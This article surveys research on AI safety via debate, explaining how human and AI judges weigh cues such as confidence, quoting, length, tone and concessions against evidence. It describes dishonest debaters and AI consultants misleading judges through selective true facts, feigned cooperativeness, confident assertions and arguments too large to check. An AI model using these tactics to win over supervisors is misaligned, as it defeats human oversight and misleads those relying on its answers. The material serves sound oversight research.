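# Behavioral heuristics judges use to pick a winner in AI debates

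## How AI debates are set up and what a judge can go by

In an AI debate, two debaters defend opposing answers to a question before a judge who knows less about it than they do. The debaters may be AI systems or people standing in for them, and the judge may be a person or a weaker AI model. After some rounds of argument, the judge picks a winner. AI safety researchers study debate as a way to get true answers from systems that know more than the people supervising them.

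A judge in that position cannot check everything the debaters claim, but can more easily observe how they behave. One debater may sound certain while the other hedges, or one may fill every speech with quotations while the other admits a mistake. Whether such behavior indicates who has the true answer matters beyond the single verdict, because the plan is to train AI systems on judges' decisions. Training will strengthen any habit that wins debates, whether or not it has anything to do with truth.

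### Why researchers proposed debate

Irving, Christiano and Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed AI debate in *AI safety via debate* (2018). People can show a machine how to do some tasks. They cannot perform others, such as making a simulated robot do a backflip, but can recognize success. Human feedback is limited, however, because some answers have flaws too subtle for a person to find. They proposed having a second, equally capable system look for these flaws and letting the first one reply.

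Their example is a debate about where to go on vacation. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice points out that the traveler's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge does not have to think of passports, because each debater raises a fact when they need it to win.

Debate relies on the assumption that, as Irving and colleagues put it, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If it holds, a debater does best by telling the truth as convincingly as possible, since a false claim gives the opponent a winning reply. They supported this assumption with a result from complexity theory. If the debaters play perfectly and the judge can do only quick (polynomial-time) computations, debate can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a moderate amount of memory and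 no limit on time. The same judge, checking a single answer with no opponent to attack it, can settle only questions in NP, a class believed to be much smaller.

The researchers thought only experiments could settle whether the assumption holds for human judges, who are not polynomial-time programs. They worried that judges would believe whatever they already wanted to hear, and admitted that training a system to be as convincing as possible sounds a lot like training it to deceive. They also described a case in which a debater makes one emotionally convincing point and one weaker point, and the opponent shows that the weaker one was misleading. Under their proposed rules, that should be enough for the debater to lose, but a judge may still be tempted to go with the convincing point.

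Testing debate on systems smarter than people was impossible in 2018, so "AI Safety via Debate" suggested a substitute: give the debaters information that the judge cannot see. This replaces "thinks better" with "knows more." In the paper's first experiment, the judge was a program that had to identify a handwritten digit from six pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were chosen at random, and 88.9% of the time when two debating programs took turns choosing them. The debaters could only reveal pixels, which left them no way to use bluster or charm, so the experiment could not show what happens when debaters use language.

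In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues (2020) described debates they ran at OpenAI, in which people argued over short, tricky physics problems. They compared the supervision problem to paying a physicist according to how good the answers look to a layperson, which rewards lazy and incorrect answers. In free-form debates, the dishonest debater often dodged questions, pretended not to understand them, or steered the discussion away from the weak part of the argument. Debates did not work reliably even with very smart, motivated judges who spent about an hour on them. In response, they changed the rules so that each round narrowed the dispute to a smaller claim. The judge was to assume that at least one debater never lies, so a single proven lie would decide the debate. Barnes and colleagues noted that judging this way can be much easier than weighing the overall strength of two cases.

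### One debate, step by step

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, went back to free-form text but tied the arguments to a document. Their 19 participants, most of them undergraduates on New York University's debate team, served as both debaters and judges. The questions came from the hard subset of QuALITY, a reading test about long texts. Most readers got these questions wrong when they had 45 seconds to look at the text, but readers with unlimited time got them right. The texts were old science-fiction stories averaging about 28,000 characters. Debaters could read the story but the judge could not, and general knowledge was almost no help because the plots are invented.

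Each debate has two possible answers, one correct and one wrong, and the experimenters randomly assign one to each debater. The debater with the correct answer is called the honest side and the other the dishonest side. These names refer only to the assigned answers, so the honest side can still lie. In a debate on the story "Stalemate in Space," the honest side lied about the plot, the opponent exposed the lie, and the judge put 99% on the wrong answer.

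The judge begins by giving a probability for each answer, usually close to 50/50. Both debaters then write their opening statements at the same time, so neither sees the other's. Each speech can be up to 750 characters long, including up to 250 characters of verified quotes, which are passages that software has confirmed appear word for word in the story. The judge sees these quotes in yellow, along with their position in the text. After the openings, the debaters take turns. Between rounds, the judge can ask questions, demand evidence and update the probabilities. The debaters see all of this, so they know how they are doing and can adapt.

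The judge also decides when to stop, and the scoring rule makes this a real decision. If *p* is the probability that the judge finally gives to the correct answer, and *t* is the number of times the judge chose to continue, the score is

log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*.

A judge who stays at 50% scores −1 before the penalty for continuing. Putting 99% on the correct answer scores about −0.01, and putting 99% on the wrong one scores about −6.6, so confident errors are penalized heavily. The penalty for another round is small by comparison. A judge at 90% benefits from continuing if the round can be expected to raise that figure by about two points. Judges still sometimes stopped too soon. In a debate on "The Avenger," one stopped after the opening statements with 70% on the wrong answer. Debaters score the logarithm of the probability the judge gives to their own answer, whether or not it is correct,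 so their scoring rule rewards only persuasion.

### Consultancy and the first results

To find out what the second debater adds, Michael and colleagues compared debate with consultancy, in which a single expert argues for one answer while the judge asks questions. The consultant argues for the correct answer half of the time, and the judge does not know when. The consultant's speeches and quotations can be twice as long as a debater's, so the judge can get as much text per round as in a debate. Consultancy stands in for the worst case of ordinary training on human feedback, in which a model actively tries to convince people that a wrong answer is correct.

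Judges picked the correct answer in 84% of 154 human debates and 74% of 96 human consultancies, a difference that is barely statistically significant (*p* = 0.04). Because some of the questions were flawed or arguable, the team estimated that even a perfect judge would reach only about 92.5%. When GPT-4 argued instead of humans, accuracy was 78% in debate and 80% in consultancy, a difference too small to be meaningful. GPT-4 was a poor debater that offered little new evidence from round to round and was bad at defending wrong answers.

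Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used the same kind of stories, but all their debaters were AI models. Each debate had three rounds, and in each round both sides wrote speeches of up to 150 words at the same time. To make the debaters more persuasive, they used best-of-N, generating N candidate arguments (here 16) and keeping the one that a model predicted the judge would find most convincing. Software marked every quotation as verified or unverified, and judges were told to trust only the verified ones. Human judges reached 88% accuracy in debate and 78% in consultancy, while AI judges reached 76% and 54%.

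Both experiments used models from 2023 and early 2024, which later models have long since surpassed. Their transcripts are still useful, especially the human ones, because they record what judges were thinking as they changed their minds. Work on debate has continued. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) outlined how a structured argument that an AI system is safe might rest on debate. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) came out of a collaboration with the Australian AI Safety Institute.

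### Cues and content

A cue is a feature of how a debater argues that a judge can notice without assessing whether the argument is right. Content is the part the judge does have to assess, namely the evidence and whether the conclusion follows from it. A cue's validity is how much more often the honest side shows it than the dishonest side. This is separate from the judge's reliance on the cue, which is how far it moves the verdict when the evidence stays the same.

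One debate that Michael and colleagues published shows both cues and content. It is about "The Cool War," a story in which a Russian spy named Pashkov sells small arms to some Cubans, and the question is why he does it. The honest side had to argue that he wanted scapegoats for his own plans, and the dishonest side that he wanted the Cubans to make trouble for the Americans.

The dishonest debater had a good quotation, in which Pashkov tells the Cubans, "We favor any disturbance close to the United States." The honest debater quoted a report that two Cuban agents had been arrested with a cache of small arms and were complaining that a Russian had framed them. The judge leaned 70% toward the dishonest debater, on the grounds that the honest debater had not mentioned arms, though they were in the quotation. The honest debater replied, "Judge are u serious?" and pointed to the words. The dishonest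 debater, meanwhile, quoted some friendly talk between Pashkov and the Cubans and called it "clear proof" of an alliance against the United States.

The indignation and the "clear proof" are both cues that add no evidence. The honest side then gave the judge evidence to reason about. It quoted a later scene in which Pashkov takes an invoice he has lifted from the Cubans and leaves it in a stolen car, and then a line showing that the authorities found it there. Someone who plants his customers' paperwork in a stolen car is setting them up, and the positions of the quotes confirmed that he planted it after the sale. The judge put 99% on the honest side, partly because the dishonest side had not contested any of this evidence. That silence is also a cue, but a reasonable one to use against an opponent who has read the same story and is trying to win.

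In a consultancy on the same question, the judge instead ended up favoring the wrong answer, with 60% confidence. The consultant, who was arguing for that answer, was agreeable, opening replies with "Sure!" and "Totally" and quoting long stretches of the story over eleven speeches. When the judge asked for the best evidence on the other side, the consultant brought up the Cubans' arrest and presented it as something an opponent would have to "spin." One speech included the moment when Pashkov pockets the invoice, but none mentioned that he later leaves it in the stolen car. The judge suspected that something was missing but couldn't say what.

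Transcripts like these cannot show how much a cue affects a verdict, because manner and evidence change together. Experiments can separate the two. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people judge AI-written debates about detective stories. They changed how one side presented its case but kept the facts of the story the same. The changes moved verdicts toward that side by 8.6 percentage points on average.

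### Six cues

Six cues come up repeatedly in research on debate, and a sensible judge could give a reason for paying attention to each one.

Debater confidence is how sure a debater sounds or claims to be, while judge confidence is the probability a judge assigns to their own verdict. In a debate on "Cosmic Yo-Yo," about who owns an asteroid, the honest side quoted a character stating the legal rule and added, "Debate's over, the text says my option verbatim." The judge went from 50% to 85%. A debater's confidence can be informative because debaters can see the story and know whether it supports them, and bluffing is risky when the opponent can see it too. In this case, however, the quotation was strong by itself, and the judge praised the quotation.

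In the opening round of that same debate, the dishonest side had three verified quotes to the honest side's one, but its three were just characters' names. The number of quotes can therefore mislead a judge, even though quotes are easy to count, verified ones cannot be made up, and it is natural to expect the side with the truth to find more to quote.

Specificity is how many details a debater commits to, such as who did what, where and in what order. When GPT-4 argued both sides of the "Cool War" question, it talked about Pashkov's "broader strategy" until the judge complained, "i need more specificity." The human debater on the honest side had named the invoice and the car. Details help a judge because they are easy to contradict, so a debater who invents them takes a risk.

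Length is how much a debater writes. A debater with plenty of evidence will usually want all the space available, so a very short speech suggests the debater has nothing left to say. In a debate on "The Princess and the Physicist," the dishonest side's second speech was a single sentence asking for the judge's vote because it would make the debater happy. But the extra words in a long speech can also be padding. Khan and colleagues set word limits partly because AI judges show verbosity bias, a preference for longer arguments regardless of what the extra words add.

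The judge in the "Princess" debate also considered tone, which covers politeness, hostility, humor and the like. The judge wrote that the dishonest side's emojis were annoying and would have counted against that debater "even if B's the honest debater." The vote was correct, but the emojis had nothing to do with the story. Judges have better reason to consider tone when it shows whether a debater is trying to help them understand or change the subject.

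Willingness to concede is the hardest of the six to interpret. Admitting a mistake weakens a debater's case, so a debater who does it can seem to care about getting things right, but the admission also confirms that they said something false. In a debate on "Jupiter's Joke," the honest debater had placed some stolen emeralds on the wrong planet. When the opponent pointed this out, the honest debater agreed and said they had read the passage too quickly. The judge called it a "flat-out lie" and put 90% on the wrong answer.

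## When a cue helps a judge and when it stops helping

### Validity and reliance

The psychologist Egon Brunswik studied how people estimate things they cannot observe directly. *Brunswik's fundamental principle explained* (Scholten, Schumacher and Kelber, 2026) illustrates his theory with a tourist in Manhattan who has to guess the heights of skyscrapers. The tourist can use cues, such as the number of floors in a building or how it compares with the buildings around it. Brunswik pictured such cues as a lens between a person and a hidden fact, so psychologists call his theory the lens model. The tourist guesses well when the weight given to each cue matches the cue's validity, which is how closely it tracks the true height.

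A debate judge is in much the same position, with the correct answer in place of the height. Later psychologists turned the lens model into an equation, which in its simplest form is

*accuracy* = *G* × *R*ₑ × *R*ᵢ.

Accuracy here is the correlation between the judgments and the truth. *R*ₑ is how well the best weighting of the cues predicts the truth, *G* is how closely the judge's weighting matches the best one, and *R*ᵢ is how consistently the judge applies their weighting. Because these terms multiply, accuracy can't exceed *R*ₑ. If honest and dishonest debaters behave almost alike, a judge who relies on behavior will do badly no matter how careful they are.

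People can learn which cues to trust if someone tells them the correct answer after each guess. Scholten and colleagues cite a review of 86 studies in which people reached high accuracy this way, though they applied their own rules inconsistently. Beginners tend to follow the most noticeable cue instead of the most valid one. For this reason, Michael and colleagues showed their judges the correct answer after every debate. Nobody can give judges this feedback on questions beyond human knowledge, so they will have to rely on what they learned from easier questions, where the same cues may have been more or less reliable.

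AI judges can also fail to use valid cues. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, asked language models whether people or AI systems had written various German texts. The models' internal states contained enough information for simple classifiers to separate the two groups, but the models' answers did not separate them and often ranked the texts the wrong way round. *What Counts as Evidence?* (2026) tested 13 models on 500 scenarios and found that models that recognize the same cue can give it very different weights. An AI judge that correctly identifies the more confident debater may therefore ignore confidence when picking a winner, or follow it blindly.

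### How accurate one cue can make a judge

Suppose a judge ignores everything except one cue, such as whether a debater gives a page reference. If only one side shows the cue, the judge picks that side. If both or neither show it, the judge flips a coin. Let *h* be the probability that the honest side shows the cue and *d* the probability that the dishonest side does.

Now let *a* be the probability that only the honest side shows it and *b* the probability that only the dishonest side does. The judge is right in all of the first group of debates, wrong in all of the second, and right in half of the ties:

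accuracy = *a* + ½(1 − *a* − *b*) = ½ + (*a* − *b*)/2.

Debates in which both sides show the cue count toward both *h* and *d*, so they cancel when one is subtracted from the other. That makes *a* − *b* equal to *h* − *d*, and

accuracy = ½ + (*h* − *d*)/2.

The difference *h* − *d* is the cue's validity. The formula does not require the debaters to act independently, which matters because real debaters react to each other.

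The table gives results for 100 debates in which the honest side shows the cue 70% of the time. The middle columns are calculated on the assumption that each side's behavior is independent of the other's.

| Dishonest side shows the cue | Only honest side shows it | Only dishonest side shows it | Ties | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% of the time | 42 | 12 | 46 | 42 + 23 = 65 |
| 70% of the time | 21 | 21 | 58 | 21 + 29 = 50 |
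| 90% of the time | 7 | 27 | 66 | 7 + 33 = 40 |

Honest debaters usually give page references, and they do so at the same rate in every row. To decide whether to trust page references, a judge also has to know how often dishonest debaters give them. If dishonest debaters give them 90% of the time, the judge would do better to flip a coin in every debate than to follow the cue. Voting against the cue would be better still, since the judge would be right 60% of the time, but only until dishonest debaters noticed and stopped giving page references.

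The more often a judge relies on a cue, the more the cue affects accuracy, whether it helps or harms. If the judge follows the cue in a fraction *r* of debates and guesses in the rest, accuracy is ½ + *r*(*h* − *d*)/2. A cue that gives 65% accuracy when the judge always follows it gives 57.5% when the judge follows it half of the time, and one that gives 40% gives 45%.

Real judges also read the arguments, so a cue should shift their opinion without deciding it. In the first row, the side that shows the cue alone is the honest one 42 times out of 54, so the odds that it is honest are 3.5 to 1. Suppose the evidence has made a judge 80% confident in one answer, but the judge sees the cue only on the other side. If the cue and the evidence are independent, the judge's confidence should drop to about 53%. In the second row the odds are even, so the judge's confidence should stay at 80%.

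A judge can also check the most valid cue first and go to the next only if that one does not separate the debaters, a strategy psychologists call take-the-best. According to Scholten and colleagues, most people use it only in tightly restricted tasks, such as when looking up each cue costs something. Otherwise they usually add the cues up. Adding can mislead a judge when cues tend to occur together. A debater who quotes more will often write more too, so a judge who credits both is partly counting the same thing twice.

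### Why some cues last and others wear out

Whether *d* stays low depends on how hard it is for a dishonest debater to show the cue. Economists and biologists study this problem in signaling theory. In the economist Michael Spence's 1973 model of the job market, able workers signal their ability by doing something that less able workers find harder, such as getting a degree. Getting a degree would improve any worker's chances, but only able workers find it worth the effort, so employers can tell the two groups apart.

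A signal can stay honest even when honest senders lose almost nothing by sending it, as long as fakers would lose a lot. Számadó, Samu and Takács (2022), in *Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling*, attribute honesty to this potential loss from cheating. People often assume instead that a signal is honest because sending it is a burden. The biologist Amotz Zahavi argued along these lines in the 1970s, proposing that a peacock's tail is a reliable sign of quality because it is a handicap. Penn and Számadó (2019), in *The Handicap Principle*, call that idea erroneous. In Alan Grafen's model, which biologists usually cite in support of Zahavi's idea, signals are honest because low-quality males lose more than high-quality males from the same increase in display. The loss that honest signalers actually bear is neither necessary nor sufficient for honesty.

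Signals can also stay reliable when cheats have less to gain from them, but in a debate both sides want to win equally. A cue can therefore stay valid only if showing it takes more effort or risk for the dishonest side. Suppose a cue's effect on the judge is worth *v* to a debater, and the effort and risk of showing it amount to *c*ₕ for the honest side and *c*_d for the dishonest side. The cue separates the two sides when *c*ₕ < *v* < *c*_d. Length alone would not meet this condition, because a long speech takes the same effort whether or not it is true, but a checkable detail might, because inventing one is risky.

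The more a judge relies on a cue, the higher *v* gets, until eventually it exceeds *c*_d and dishonest debaters start showing the cue too. This is a case of Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control.

Something like this happened on Freelancer.com, a site for short coding and marketing jobs. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) measured how closely each application was tailored to the job. Before AI writing tools became common, an application that was one standard deviation more tailored improved a worker's chances as much as asking for $26 less, on bids between $30 and $250. Tailoring took effort and predicted whether the worker would finish the job, so employers had good reason to value it. Once AI could write the applications, tailoring no longer predicted this, and employers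 became much less willing to pay for it. In a simulation of the same market without written signals, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often.

Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, found that the correlation between tailoring a letter and getting a reply from the employer fell by 52% after the site introduced its own AI writing tool in April 2023. The drop appeared within a month and was larger among experienced employers. Workers who tailored their letters themselves also lost the benefit, because employers could not tell which letters were written with the tool. Employers turned to workers' track records, which are harder to fake. A debate judge often cannot do the same, because two copies of one AI model arguing against each other have the same record.

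Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, asked how much weight a decision-maker should give to a measure that people can manipulate. In their model, what the decision-maker sees is

*x* = *η* + *mβγ*,

where *η* is what a person would do if nothing depended on it, *β* is the weight the decision-maker gives to *x*, *γ* is the person's skill at gaming, and *m* is how easy the measure is to manipulate. The decision-maker wants to know *η*, but raising *β* increases the gaming mixed in with it.

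Suppose the right weight on a measure is 1 when nobody is gaming it. Once the decision-maker uses that weight, people adjust and the measure becomes less informative, so the decision-maker lowers the weight, and people adjust again. This might settle at 0.7, where the weight in use is also the best weight for the resulting data. Frankel and Kartik prove that the decision-maker would do better to commit to a lower weight, such as 0.6. Because 0.7 is already the best weight for the existing data, a slightly lower weight uses those data almost as well, and it also reduces gaming, which makes the data more informative. This commitment is hard to keep because, with less gaming, the best weight might rise to 0.75, and a decision-maker who looks only at the case at hand will be tempted to raise the weight again.

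The model is about decision makers such as lenders and search engines, but a debate judge whose verdicts train the debaters also has to choose how much weight to give a measure. In the model, the best weight is lower than the measure's current validity would justify, but still above zero.

### What an opponent changes

A consultant who sounds certain has nobody to answer them. In a debate, the opponent can copy a cue or attack it.

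A cue stops helping the judge once both sides show it equally often. If a dishonest debater matches the honest side's page references every time, the two sides always tie on that cue and the judge has to guess. Honest debaters may have to copy too. In the last row of the table, dishonest debaters show the cue 90% of the time, so honest debaters who stay at 70% lose debates they should win. If they also go up to 90%, the judge's accuracy returns to 50%. Both sides then use part of their speeches to show a cue that no longer helps the judge.

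The opponent can instead point out that the cue is empty, for instance that a page reference leads to a passage about something else. If the judge accepts this, they stop relying on the cue for that debate. This objection works best against cues that involve a claim, since a confident tone contains nothing to refute. It can also work against a debater who is telling the truth. Michael and colleagues mention wrong verdicts in which the dishonest side convinced the judge that the honest side had lied.

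In a debate, judges can also see whether the opponent leaves a claim unchallenged, a cue that consultancy lacks. In the human experiments, consultants used an average of 402 of the 500 characters available for quotes in each round, while the two debaters together used 362. Judges still did better with debates. Michael and colleagues suggest that a consultant needs a lot of evidence because nobody has reason to believe their claims, whereas a debater's claim becomes more credible when a well-informed opponent fails to refute it. This cue helps judges because false claims are harder to defend than true ones.

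A judge who treats the lack of a specific objection as a sign of truth can still accept a false conclusion. Barnes and colleagues found that a dishonest debater could make an argument so large that the opponent knew it contained a mistake but could not find it. An opponent also has nothing to refute when every statement is accurate, but *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* points out that debaters can still influence a judge through which true facts they present and how they frame them.

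### The dispute over how judges should decide

Irving and colleagues wanted the judge to choose the debater who gave the most true and useful information. In *How should AI debate be judged?* (2020), the alignment researcher Abram Demski asked what that should mean in practice. A judge could use everything they have seen, including how the debaters behaved, to make their best guess about which answer is true, or they could reward a debater only for arguments that establish the answer.

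Voting for the best guess uses all the available information. When the arguments are inconclusive, a judge who ignores a cue that is right 65% of the time is less likely to reach the correct verdict and gains nothing in return, at least in that debate. This approach also tolerates mistakes. Michael and colleagues departed from the original proposal by not telling judges to penalize lies as heavily as possible, because honest debaters sometimes misread the story and it can be hard to tell whether someone has lied. Instead, they asked judges to work out which answer the question's author had marked as correct, using whatever they knew about how debaters behave. Judges still came to vote strongly against anyone they caught in an obvious lie, without being told to, and they could make exceptions.

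Demski thought that best-guess judging would train debaters badly. Suppose the question is the sum of a long list of numbers, and the judge can add only two numbers at a time. A good debater should split the list in half, state the sum of each half, and invite the opponent to challenge one of them. The debaters repeat this until they are disputing the sum of just two numbers, which the judge can check. Early in training, however, the judge has no reason to believe either side's sums, so splitting the list earns a debater no reward. Catching the opponent in a lie may not earn any either, since it does not show that the debater's own answer is right.

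Late in training the problem is reversed, and a cue can become too reliable. Demski considers debates in which one debater chooses an answer first and the other has to choose a different one. A skilled first debater will take the true answer, and the judge will learn to trust whoever went first. In an invented dialogue, Demski has the first debater announce that the sum is 92 and refuse to explain, because any explanation would give the opponent something to attack. Going first is then an almost perfectly valid cue, so the judge picks the right answer, but the first debater no longer needs an argument, and nothing in the training would catch it if it began to lie.

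Demski considered and rejected other rules. If every unrefuted statement counts as true, the last speaker has an advantage. If the first debater to say something false loses, debaters have an incentive to say as little as possible.

Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the original debate proposal, answered that the rule should depend on how much time is left. With no time left, the judge should give their best guess. If there was time for more rounds and nobody challenged anything, the judge should assume that each debater could have defended each statement in the remaining time. A debater who justifies an answer will then beat one who only asserts it, and a debater who justifies it dishonestly can expect a challenge. Judges should stay unsure about anything that short debates cannot settle.

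In this form of best-guess judging, the judge draws conclusions from a debater's decision not to challenge a claim. Under the rules that Barnes and colleagues used, if a debater conceded an objection, judges were to assume that they would probably have accepted it after a full debate. Christiano's answer depends on debaters being able to find each other's mistakes, so the oversized arguments that Barnes and colleagues described are a serious problem for it. Christiano called the question of how much a judge can infer from an unchallenged claim "basically the open research question."

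Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, defended relying on the judge's honest opinion in the same discussion. She argued that if judges' verdicts provide too little feedback early in training, developers can start by training the system on human debates. She also argued that if the rules assign one debater to "yes" and the other to "no," neither can choose the true answer first. Demski agreed that assigning the answers greatly reduced the problem. The experiments by Michael and colleagues and by Khan and colleagues do this, which removes the cue that worried Demski, but debaters can still produce other cues themselves, such as a confident tone.

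Samuel Bowman, one of Michael's co-authors, proposed a stricter standard in a talk, *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*. A judge might think one debater was clearer and more cooperative and answered every point the other side made, but still stay at 50-50 because that debater had not fully shown that the answer must be right. Many debates would end undecided. Bowman accepts this as long as the verdicts judges do reach are correct, because an unreliable answer about, for example, which molecule might treat a new disease is of little use.

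The standard protects judges from false answers by requiring a satisfactory argument and having an opponent attack it. Bowman wants both because he does not trust human reasoning to check arguments without help, but he does not want a verdict to depend on the opponent having raised every objection. When an audience member asked what would happen if both AI systems lacked the right theory and so missed the mistake, Bowman replied that the judge has to check the sources and the logic, not merely notice that one side is doing a better job. He and Christiano differ most on this point. Christiano thinks an opponent's silence can support a claim that the judge cannot check, while Bowman thinks the judge should be able to follow the whole argument.

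*Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, from the same research program, explains that letting the judge leave a debate undecided makes it harder for a dishonest debater to win. That debater wins only if the honest side fails to rebut its arguments and the judge finds its case sufficient and the honest side's case insufficient, so sounding better than the opponent is not enough. The option also protects against arguments too large for the judge to follow, since the judge does not have to rule on them. But it makes the honest side's job harder too, and the update questions whether the protection is necessary when occasional wrong verdicts would do little harm. For simplicity, the update's experiments required the judge to pick a winner every time.

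*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a study of training with AI judges, gives another reason to judge arguments instead of answers. A judge who has to decide whether the final answer is correct cannot stop after finding a flaw in the reasoning, because the answer may still be right. The judge then has to solve the problem independently, which is much harder than spotting one mistake and is the work that debate was supposed to save. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) goes further and gives no weight to how persuasive the AI sounds. In its setting, a single AI system has no opponent, and a person accepts the system's answer only if it passes a series of checks, each with a limited chance of letting a false claim through.

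Under the strict standard, Bowman said, a winning case would often be "pretty close to a proof," so debates could become very long, and questions whose simplest correct argument is too complicated for any human judge would never get an answer. The standard also depends on judges knowing when they have seen enough. In the human debates that Michael and colleagues ran, verdicts given with at least 95% confidence were right only 88% of the time, compared with 84% for all verdicts. Some of the gap between confidence and accuracy comes from flawed questions, and the judges were told to guess the marked answer, not to wait for something like a proof. But Bowman reported that after months of practice they still confidently chose the wrong answer on 6% or 7% of the questions.

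Much of the disagreement comes from people wanting verdicts for different purposes. If someone needs an answer now and the debaters' habits are fixed, a judge can hardly do better than a best guess, and ignoring a valid cue makes that guess worse. If developers will use the verdict to train the debaters, it also shapes the debaters' later habits, and the result Frankel and Kartik proved suggests giving easily copied cues less weight than their current reliability would justify. Developers could use a different rule for each purpose, rewarding only established arguments in training and taking a best guess when they need an answer. But Demski also required that people be able to follow a rule, and a judge who has noticed that one debater sounds sure and the other sounds rattled may be unable to disregard this when told to.

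## What judges say they rely on, and what reviews of wrong verdicts found

Khan and colleagues surveyed human judges about how they made decisions partway through their study, after an experiment in which 21 people read finished transcripts of AI debates. Sixteen of the 21 responded. Thirteen of them (81%) said they mostly relied on quotes to decide, and none said they usually made up their mind after the first round.

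### Quotes and length

Judges who said they relied on quotes may have read each one to see whether it supported the answer, or they may have used the number of quotes as a cue and trusted the side with more. The survey result fits both explanations. The setup also encouraged judges to rely on quotes, because the verified ones, which the interface highlighted in green, were the only text they could be sure was genuine, so judges who said they did this had at least understood the task.

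Nine of the 16 judges (56%) said longer arguments were easier to judge, and six (38%) said length made no difference. Judges who had not read the story may simply have welcomed the extra context, without finding the longer arguments more convincing. The researchers asked before they had set any word limits. In their next experiment, arguments ran 80 to 110 words in some debates and 300 to 350 in others. Accuracy on finished transcripts stayed between 86% and 92% throughout their main series of experiments, although they kept changing the word limits, prompts and questions. Longer arguments may therefore have felt easier to judge without making judges much more accurate. Because both debaters always had the same limit, the researchers could not tell whether people favor the longer of two speeches.

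The people who answered the survey were also a selected group. Khan and colleagues started with 30 judges, who had to explain every verdict in writing. They dropped judges who were in the bottom quarter for agreement with the others or whose explanations they rated as low quality. A judge who kept writing that one debater sounded surer would probably have been rated poorly. Once the judges had finished a week of training on easier questions, the researchers stopped telling them whether their verdicts were right, so a judge who mostly relied on quotes had no way to find out how well this worked on the hard questions.

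### Advice judges gave each other

In the experiments by Michael and colleagues, judges learned the correct answer after each debate and met regularly to discuss wrong verdicts. Most of the advice they collected is about consultants and AI debaters, because they already had plenty of practice with human debates by the time the meetings became regular.

One piece of advice for judges was not to believe a debater "just because they engage with you as a judge." The same list includes advice to dishonest consultants that acting compliant can help, especially when the judge is getting suspicious, and advice to everyone to be as cooperative as possible and answer even unimportant questions. If honest and dishonest experts both follow this advice, a judge can't use cooperativeness to tell them apart. The consultant who opened replies with "Sure!" and "Totally" while defending the wrong answer about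 "The Cool War" was doing what the list recommends.

Most of the other advice for judging consultancies is about getting evidence without having to trust the consultant. Judges should ask for the text around a quote, or for passages from parts of the story the consultant has not mentioned, even ones picked at random. They should describe how the other answer could be true and see whether the consultant can disprove it. Asking for evidence against the other answer works better than asking for evidence in its favor, because a dishonest consultant can answer the second request by saying the story contains none.

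With AI debaters, the judges did recommend treating very few quotes, or quotes unrelated to the surrounding argument, as signs of dishonesty, because GPT-4 was bad at making evidence fit a wrong answer. They also suggested asking it about the other answer or for a summary of the whole story, because its replies often revealed the dishonesty. The results fit this advice. Judges were right in 87% of consultancies when GPT-4 defended the wrong answer, but in only 74% when it defended the correct one. Human consultants who defended the wrong answer fooled judges 40% of the time.

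These signs depended on the weaknesses of one 2023 model, GPT-4, and helped less when it was honest. Michael and colleagues suggest that a judge who catches a clumsy lie has a strong reason to vote against the consultant, but a judge who catches nothing cannot be sure the consultant is honest. GPT-4 also quoted less than half as much overall as human debaters and consultants, so a judge could easily mistake its usual style for dishonesty.

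Judges also rated both sides from 1 to 5 on a form after each debate. GPT-4 debaters averaged 1.6 for how well they answered each other's arguments, while human debaters averaged 2.5. The ratings for evidence were closer, at 2.2 for GPT-4 and 2.5 for humans. Judges evidently noticed whether debaters responded to each other, though the averages do not show whether this changed any verdicts.

### What reviewers blamed for wrong verdicts

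Both research teams reviewed the debates that judges got wrong and labeled the causes. Michael and colleagues reviewed 24 such debates, out of 154 between humans. Khan and colleagues reviewed just under 60, reading the judges' explanations and the relevant parts of the stories as well as the transcripts. A wrong verdict could have several causes, so the percentages add up to more than 100.

| Cause of the wrong verdict | Michael and colleagues | Khan and colleagues |
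|---|---|---|
| Honest side used or chose evidence badly | 46% | 67% |
| Judge missed an argument or key evidence | 38% | 25% |
| Judge followed a mistaken intuition | 29% | 5% |
| Honest side did not properly answer the opponent | 21% | 26% |
| Judge decided on "superficial behaviors" | 13% | no such label |
| Rhetoric and style persuaded the judge | 8% | no such label |

The two rows about style cover three debates and two debates. Some debates may have received both labels, so style played a part in between three and five of the 24 wrong verdicts. In consultancy, each label applied to two of about 25 wrong verdicts. With numbers this small, a single debate changes the percentage by four points. The 95% confidence interval for the label that covers three debates runs from about 3% to 32%, so there are too few cases to tell whether style is a minor or major cause of mistakes.

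The table's labels are also too broad to show which cue misled a judge. "Superficial behaviors" could include confidence, politeness or the number of quotes. Other rows may involve cues too. In two of the 24 debates, the honest side said something false and the opponent exposed it, as happened with the emeralds in "Jupiter's Joke." A judge who then votes against the honest side is reacting to how that debater behaved. The same may be true when the honest side fails to answer an objection and the judge takes the silence as an admission.

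When Khan and colleagues reviewed wrong verdicts, their most common explanation was that the honest debater chose quotes poorly. Often the story contained a passage that clearly proved the correct answer or disproved the opponent's claim, but the honest debater left it out or repeated a quote from an earlier round. This explains why the judge lacked good evidence, but not why the judge preferred the wrong answer. With weak evidence on both sides, a judge might go by which plot seems more plausible or which debater sounds more certain, and reviewers could blame poor quotes in either case. The review also had no label for style, so it could not have identified style as a cause.

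Khan and colleagues' review of consultancies comes closer to isolating misplaced trust. In 14% of the wrong verdicts there, the judge went along with a dishonest consultant who had offered no plausible evidence. Something other than evidence must have persuaded the judge in these cases, perhaps the consultant's manner or a habit of believing what people say. The paper gives no such figure for debates.

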